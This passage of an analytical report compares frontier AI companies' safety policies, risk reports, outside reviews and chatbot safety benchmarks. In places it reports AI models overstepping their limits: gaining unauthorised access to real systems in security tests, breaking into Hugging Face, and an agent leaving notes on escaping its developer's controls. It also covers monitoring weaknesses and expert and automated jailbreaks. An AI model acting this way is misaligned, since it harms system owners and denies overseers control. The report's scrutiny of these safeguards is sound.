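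Karnofsky replies that he doubts any leading AI company would stop for long because of a voluntary policy, so the old promise was worth less than it seemed. He argues that it is better to admit this before a crisis than to abandon the promise at the last moment. He also thinks the change could help regulators, because it makes clear that companies cannot keep the risk low by themselves. One commenter on his explanation had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was more disappointed by what they saw as his willingness to avoid responsibility for the state of regulation. GovAI had mixed views of the new policy.

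Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would not have paused for years, so dropping the promise probably had little direct effect on development. The damage to the company's credibility may be larger. People who relied on the 2023 promise now have reason to doubt Anthropic's later promises, including ones it could keep. However, Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, so even a voluntary promise was not easy to drop.

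### How the Roadmap goals turned out

Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of changes to its Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the goals' original wording. Five of the goals Anthropic set in February 2026 were no longer on the Roadmap by late October.

| Original goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
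| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two started by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The first two of these were easy. Anthropic had said it was highly confident it would write the report and start the projects, and neither made its models safer by itself. After writing the report, Anthropic decided not to set a further public goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be right, but outsiders can't check progress on an internal process.

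The jailbreak goal was harder. Anthropic pays outside participants to find ways around its classifiers, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them combined. In February it was only moderately confident of success because this was a research problem. It then built an automated system and compared it with the participants' work on eight questions about biological weapons, using three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

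This is the best result so far for the new approach, because Anthropic finished a difficult task almost three months early. But Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself and has published only a summary. Each win was also only an attack that worked better on Anthropic's own classifiers than any the human participants had found, so the company still had to use what it learned to strengthen the classifiers.

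The goal Anthropic retired concerned Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely, which seems a sensible response to the result. Anthropic had also planned to test its arguments about Claude's behaviour by examining models deliberately trained to misbehave, but admitted doing so less extensively than it had intended. It missed this part of the goal, and retired the goal without setting a new deadline for it.

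The security projects show how a distant standard can produce smaller goals. In one, Anthropic was to study what its work would look like on isolated networks with extreme security. In May, it postponed the first deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built test environments, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It considered the goal broadly achieved, though it had done little on physical security, which was part of the original project.

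In the other project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of model weights. The check could reveal that an attacker had altered or replaced the model. It has caught one rare, harmless fault.

Both projects resemble the learning goals that Welsh and colleagues studied. Anthropic became more optimistic about isolated networks after trying to build them. If Anthropic had been required to have them running by a fixed date, it might have dismissed the idea in May.

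Three larger goals were still open in early December. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates certain cyberattacks with little or no human help. By the same date, it aims to have complete records of its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 2027, it aims to finish most of a long list of security improvements. These three goals will test the Roadmap better than the goals of the first few months, because they need cooperation across the company.

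### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It issued the first in February 2026 and the second, covering February to July, in August. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading.

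Karnofsky hoped that Anthropic would be more candid once admitting a problem no longer forced it to stop, and the August report shows some of that candour. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the gap in its classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses other failures from the period, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. But Anthropic had also admitted lapses in 2024 under the old policy, so the new policy's design may not be the reason for the candour.

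The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on a chain of eight claims. It first argues that the models are unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed. It then argues that hidden misalignment is unlikely to be severe and widespread, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave.

METR's staff reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic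 had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This verdict supports Anthropic's conclusion but undermines most of its argument. An argument that relies on models' limited abilities weakens as models improve, and Anthropic lists sudden gains in ability among the report's limitations. An argument based on safeguards would hold up longer, but METR's reviewers were least convinced by that part.

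The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR also depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

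The critical tone of the October review suggests that METR does not simply approve whatever Anthropic does. However, if a company can veto a review, the public may never learn about the ones it blocks, which is the same problem as with the secret rejections that Farhi and colleagues studied. The terms improved for METR's next review, in November. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether that material mattered to METR's findings.

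### When AI speeds up AI research

The November review covered automated research, where Anthropic's plan and its recommendations for the industry differ most. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at most about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

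In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, they would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

In July Anthropic added that the threshold depends on the actual speed of progress. If other sources of progress slowed by half while AI tools doubled the speed of what remained, the overall speed would not change and the models would not cross the threshold, however much the company relied on them. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. But AI could then take over a large share of research without crossing it. Anthropic revised the definition twice in the five months after the rewrite and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

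METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and a large amount of other unpublished data for the review. In October, Anthropic's Roadmap still described AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate top research teams as plausible "as soon as early 2027". Both statements could be right, because an early warning should come before the danger.

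The disagreement matters because Anthropic had removed the main penalty for admitting that a model had crossed the highest research threshold. Crossing it implied a pause under the old policy, but under version 3.4 it mainly triggers work that Anthropic already plans to do, along with an outside review if the company has removed important information from the public Risk Report. If Anthropic was still slow to recognise the change, the threshold was too hard to measure, and financial pressure was not the only problem.

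### The releases delayed in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He wrote that its classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause would give researchers six more weeks to improve the classifiers, and Amodei said it could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. The company had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

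This looks like the outcome the RSP's designers wanted. Anthropic set a standard, found that it had fallen short, and gave up revenue until it could do better. It did this nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, which suggests that a company can hold back a model without a binding commitment. The standard also concerned classifiers, an area where Anthropic had already shown it could improve. Work on this familiar problem took six weeks, far less than the years of delay that Karnofsky thought ASL-4 might require.

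But the RSP may have had little to do with the delayed release. Amodei's concerns included hacking, both by people misusing the model and by the model acting without permission. Helping people hack is not one of the four dangers in the policy's table, so the standard that caused the delay may have come from elsewhere in the company.

Events over the summer offer another explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off safeguards against hacking, and an outside company's configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude model that was allowed internet access took a series of unauthorised actions. Any company might have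 been more careful with a stronger model after such incidents, whatever its policy required.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. OpenAI did not have Anthropic's RSP, so the shared incidents probably explain at least part of the response.

Amodei also had political reasons to publicise the delay. He announced it in an essay calling for laws that would let the government block unsafe training, and he wanted to show competitors that responsible practices were possible. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that the company had filed its documents with the US securities regulator by late October. A serious incident soon after a release would have been especially expensive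 then. These motives don't rule out a sincere concern about the classifiers, and several may have contributed.

Nearly all the evidence about the delay comes from Anthropic, which chose the standard, tested the classifiers and announced the result. Cotra points out that AI companies rarely make claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic, which says they have access similar to its employees'. With that access, they could report how far short of the standard the classifiers fell in November and whether they met it when Anthropic released the model. If the scores had barely changed, the standard was probably not the main reason for the delay.

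## Comparing safety policies across AI companies

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a demanding practice, customers and staff come to expect it, and rivals adopt it too so as not to look careless. Siméon Campos, founder of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, disagreed. In October 2023, weeks after the policy was published, he argued that other industries already had stricter standards for managing risk, and that policies like Anthropic's would undercut those standards by offering companies something easier.

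### How the policies spread

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

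Nine more companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, later published frameworks, bringing the total to the twelve covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

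Three-quarters of the frameworks appeared only after companies had joined their competitors in promising governments that they would publish them by a set date. Anthropic's example probably made that promise easier to write, because governments could point to existing policies.

The documents contain more direct evidence of copying. OpenAI writes in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. These are internal reports on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. In another footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

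Companies have been slower to copy the parts of safety policies that limit executives' freedom. A Safeguards Report, by contrast, takes work to write but leaves the decision with the same people. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had a dedicated executive for AI risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a clearly defined oversight body outside the board. Only Anthropic had promised not to use contracts to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

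### Permission to follow a rival down

Several policies also let a company adopt weaker safety measures if its competitors do. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, subject to several conditions.

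| Policy | What a rival's conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires | Confirm what the rival did; judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether the added risk from a release is acceptable | No set method for weighing it |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | The safeguards Anthropic requires | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to act |
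| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to go ahead although AI poses a high risk | Explain the reasoning in a report that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |

In the version of Meta's safety policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that matched a rival's might never cross it.

OpenAI's conditions are the most specific, but they tie its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above 3, and so could every other company with the same clause. If the rival later dropped to 1, the minimum would fall again. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each company applies it only to its own change, so negligible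 increases in risk from five companies could add up to a significant one.

There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If a model that helps people hack is already freely available, blocking the same help in another product protects few people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has noted that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its competitors carry on. Ford would have been in that position if it had met the 1975 emission limits and GM had not. But the government decided whether to relax those limits. An AI company decides for itself whether to relax its own, using whatever it can learn about a rival's safeguards.

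### Who loosened first

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't support this for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted their competitor clauses in April and September 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. If anything spread from Anthropic, it was probably the competitor clause, which had been in its policy since October 2024.

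OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety policy is hard to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The new version allows it to release models with High capability if the safeguards are good enough. But the old rule also measured risk after safeguards, so part of the change was in the wording. OpenAI did narrow the policy in other ways, by no longer treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk and by dropping a programme for finding kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet. Experts were divided, and several praised the clearer risk categories.

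Google DeepMind's policy became broader but vaguer. In Judge-Lord's terms for forest standards, it gained scope and became less prescriptive. The company added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and said more about misaligned models. But an earlier version had given doubled speed as an example of its threshold for accelerated AI research, while the new one set the threshold at progress "substantially" faster than in the past. The company had also named three internal councils that might review decisions, and now it referred to an "appropriate governance function".

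Since Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind has mostly added to its policy. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has a new set of capability levels and a stricter security standard. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges it an improvement overall but finds its section on governance thin. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

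Rivals show little sign of having copied Anthropic's regular Risk Reports or its Roadmap of dated goals. OpenAI's framework still centers on reports on individual releases. When OpenAI described its security plans in August 2026, it gave few deadlines that outsiders could check.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework also contained an unmet standard. If a model reached Critical capability, the company had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

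On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

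Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. It never halted all development of Astra. It introduced new controls, moved work under them piece by piece, and then decided they were enough. In mid-August it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So it had not finished the update it had expected to make before any model reached this level.

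The threshold changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that once the company decided Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools and applied its strictest security to work on it. Its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

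Some of the other changes had a different cause. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Any company might have tightened security after such an incident, so the threshold probably prompted only the measures aimed at Astra.

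Karnofsky had expected Anthropic's ASL-4 to require a pause of perhaps years, yet OpenAI dealt with its own highest threshold in less than a month. One reason may be that people understood ASL-4 to mean protection from state-backed attackers, while OpenAI had left its Critical safeguards undefined, so it could fit the standard to what its engineers could build. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, which would normally check such a decision (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

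### Alleged breaches

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own policies.

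OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI conceded the framework was "ambiguous". Each side can find support in the text, because the framework's list of safeguards for High hacking ability has no autonomy condition, but the description of the risk beside it refers to that ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

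Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the documents unambiguous, and his reading fits the list of safeguards better than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which the company admits it cannot do reliably. It has no definitive test and uses substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

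OpenAI chose the easier interpretation when the rule began to matter. Anthropic had done much the same in May 2025, when it narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop, but it openly changed the text of its policy. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know how the state interprets the clause.

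xAI's conduct is easier to judge. It promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of its framework had included specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so.

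After the break-in at Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They quoted reports that an AI agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and that some monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They were accusing the company more of carelessness than of breaking a published safety policy. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53.

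### Scoring twelve policies

Disputes like these concern single clauses, but Stelling and colleagues compared whole policies by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. All of them, including Campos, were at SaferAI when they did this work. Each framework received a score between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing decisions. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

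Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The researchers also calculated the total for an imaginary company that matched the best score on each criterion. It reached 51 per cent, so even a company that copied every rival's best practice would not meet the whole benchmark.

Most companies could still improve a great deal by copying one another. The imaginary company scored 75 per cent for governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal risk committee, and the chipmaker Nvidia promises regular safety drills. For 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that smaller companies may find it easier to make promises they don't expect to have to keep.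 The imaginary company scored only 28 per cent for risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

These scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague policy scores badly. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, though other evaluators who looked at broader evidence ranked Meta well behind. Gaps of a few points mean little, because some governance scores differ by up to four points between the paper's text and its tables. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

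We can't tell from the study whether policies are improving overall, because it assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, before the rewrite, and because SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted model cards and research papers. The researchers did track changes at xAI and Google DeepMind during the study, and some scores fell at both companies.

### Grades and disclosure over time

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has graded companies four times.

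| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

For the latest edition, seven outside experts read evidence from public documents and companies' own answers to a survey. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and whistleblowing. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew, using their own judgment to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

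The three leaders improved during 2025 and then stopped. But the editions of the index differ in ways that could hide or exaggerate a trend. The latest one added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey, which may have contributed to its F. OpenAI's apparent fall is too small to mean anything. Its average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index lists its grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous, so an unchanged grade could conceal some progress.

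The institute also has its own views. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they can't explain the large gaps between companies.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about building and releasing their models. Researchers award a point for each of 100 yes-or-no questions on which they judge that a company has disclosed enough. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The rise is more informative than the fall because the questions stayed the same. It came partly from companies giving the researchers information they had not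 published before, so the index seems to have prompted some disclosure. In 2025 the researchers made the questions harder and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall reflects those changes and perhaps more secrecy.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani examined eight commitments that sixteen companies had signed, starting in July 2023, on subjects such as outside testing, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights. They scored each company's disclosures against a detailed guide. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised security. The company may have had good security without disclosing it,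 but outsiders could not tell whether it had kept its word.

### The race to the top

Amodei's claim fits the spread of safety frameworks better than their content. No company had a framework before September 2023, and within two years twelve did, several of them with thresholds and reports much like Anthropic's. Governments deserve a good share of the credit for that change. If the companies were racing to improve, the leaders' grades should have kept rising, but they have barely moved since late 2025. By then, three of the leaders had allowed themselves to do less if a competitor did less.

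Campos's main objection was that Anthropic had chosen safeguards without first stating what chance of disaster it would tolerate. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then estimates the risk it faces and reduces it below that level. Such a statement might cap the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage at 1 per cent per year. Two years later, all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk they would accept.

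The scores therefore support Campos on the content of the policies, but they are not a neutral test, because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework whose lead author was Campos. A company that believes nobody can estimate these probabilities would score badly however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticised the lack of numerical thresholds, but they worked partly from SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

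The scores don't show whether Campos's broader claim, that company frameworks undercut stricter standards, is right. No leading AI developer was following rules like those of the nuclear industry in 2023, so the frameworks did not draw any of them away from a stricter scheme. The timber industry's label grew in a similar way early on, mostly by bringing in companies that had no label before. The frameworks could still have done harm if governments would otherwise have demanded more. California's lawmakers built SB 53 around policies that companies write themselves. Karnofsky had hoped company policies would make this kind of law possible, while Campos had reason to fear it.

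## Technical safety bars for AI systems

A company can publish a careful safety policy and still sell a chatbot that is easy to misuse, so outsiders also test the systems. No existing product could meet two of the standards they use when those standards were introduced: the top grade on the AILuminate chatbot benchmark and SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale. Testers also try to find out whether any chatbot can resist an expert looking for a jailbreak. No certificate requires such resistance, but it is closer to what the developers of dangerous models need.

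### Five grades for chatbots

MLCommons released AILuminate on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark covers 12 hazards, five of which involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, and suicide or self-harm. Another five are non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy, and breaches of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law, depend on context.

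In the official test, a chatbot receives 12,000 prompts that MLCommons keeps private, 1,000 for each hazard. A group of AI models judges whether each reply breaks the rules, and people check a small sample of the judgements. The chatbot's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules.

Most of the grades described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) depend on how other models perform. MLCommons takes the two small open-weight models that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores as a reference. As small models become safer, the reference improves, and a chatbot that stays the same can lose its grade. "Excellent" instead has a fixed limit of 0.1 per cent violating replies, which Ghosh and colleagues set beyond what any system could then achieve in order to encourage progress.

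The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that the reference system breaks the rules in about 15.4 per cent of its replies.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Violating replies out of 12,000 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | At least 3 times as many | 5,544 or more |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 2,772 to 5,543 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 925 to 2,771 |
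| Very Good | Half as many or fewer | 13 to 924 |
| Excellent | No comparison | 12 or fewer |

The reference system has 1,848 violations, so it would earn "Very Good" by halving them. To earn "Excellent", it would have to eliminate nearly 99 per cent of the rest. If the reference system had a violation rate of only 2 per cent, "Very Good" would start at 120 violations, and reaching "Excellent" from there would still require a 90 per cent cut. Under the current reference, a developer that reduced its chatbot's violations from 900 to 50 would keep the same grade. The scale rewards partial progress among weak and average chatbots, but for the best ones it is effectively pass-or-fail, and Costrell's model predicts that people give up under that kind of standard.

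The judges' mistakes may make the top grade, "Excellent", even harder to reach. MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few dangerous replies as possible, so they often flag safe ones. This matters less for the lower four grades, because the reference system's replies trigger the same false alarms, but nothing offsets them for "Excellent". If the judges wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of safe replies, a perfect chatbot would appear to have 120 violations, ten times the limit. Adding more prompts would not help, because the false alarms would grow in proportion.

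### Who has earned which grade

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives results for the first English version, and later pages cover French and a draft Chinese test.

| Test | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 15 systems | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| French, 3 systems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese (draft), 15 systems | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

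Two of Anthropic's models earned "Very Good" in English, but so did Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Two Mistral models went from "Fair" to "Good" when testers added an output filter. Models could therefore move up one grade without a leading company's budget or a new invention.

MLCommons has since drafted a second benchmark that adds jailbreaks to the same kinds of prompt. Of 39 systems, three earned "Very Good" on ordinary prompts and none earned "Excellent". With jailbreaks added, none scored above "Good". Thirty-five of the 39 dropped at least one grade, and six of those dropped two. MLCommons planned to finish the benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed it as a draft.

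Developers have shown some interest in the benchmark but very little in its top grade. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accountancy firm KPMG. It plans to offer developers practice tests and give buyers a simple risk label, but the announcement does not include a target of reaching "Excellent". MLCommons lists other models that qualified for testing but whose makers either forbid benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results. These makers include xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, although Nvidia researchers had helped to write the benchmark.

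Companies can also pick a different test. To show that Astra resisted hacking jailbreaks, OpenAI cited its own set of requests. This habit is older than AILuminate. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

MLCommons cites car crash ratings as a precedent because five-star cars went from almost none to more than 86 per cent of sales in one large market. But IIHS named the cars it rated poor, and the bad publicity helped push their makers to improve. MLCommons hides the names in its jailbreak results, so no company has to explain a drop from "Good" to "Poor". Anonymity is fair while the test is unfinished, but it removes most of the pressure on companies to improve.

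AILuminate also does not measure whether a chatbot is useful. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well while producing nothing of value, though it expects this to be rare. A newer index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), addresses this by sending each model harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. A model does better by refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones. The index gives a score but has no pass mark, so it competes with AILuminate for attention but does not offer an easier certificate.

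### How long an expert needs

AILuminate's main test imitates people with limited skill. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get far more harmful replies.

The best record of how well experts can bypass safeguards comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in AISI's first published tests, in 2024, four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when researchers made five attempts. AISI later wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

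Leading AI systems can still be broken, but doing so now takes much more work. AISI tested the safeguards against biological weapons requests on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. AISI credits extra layers of defence at several companies, such as Anthropic's classifiers. It also thinks a novice would have needed far longer than its own staff.

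Progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's staff needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that succeeded against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert time may now overstate the effort an attack requires.

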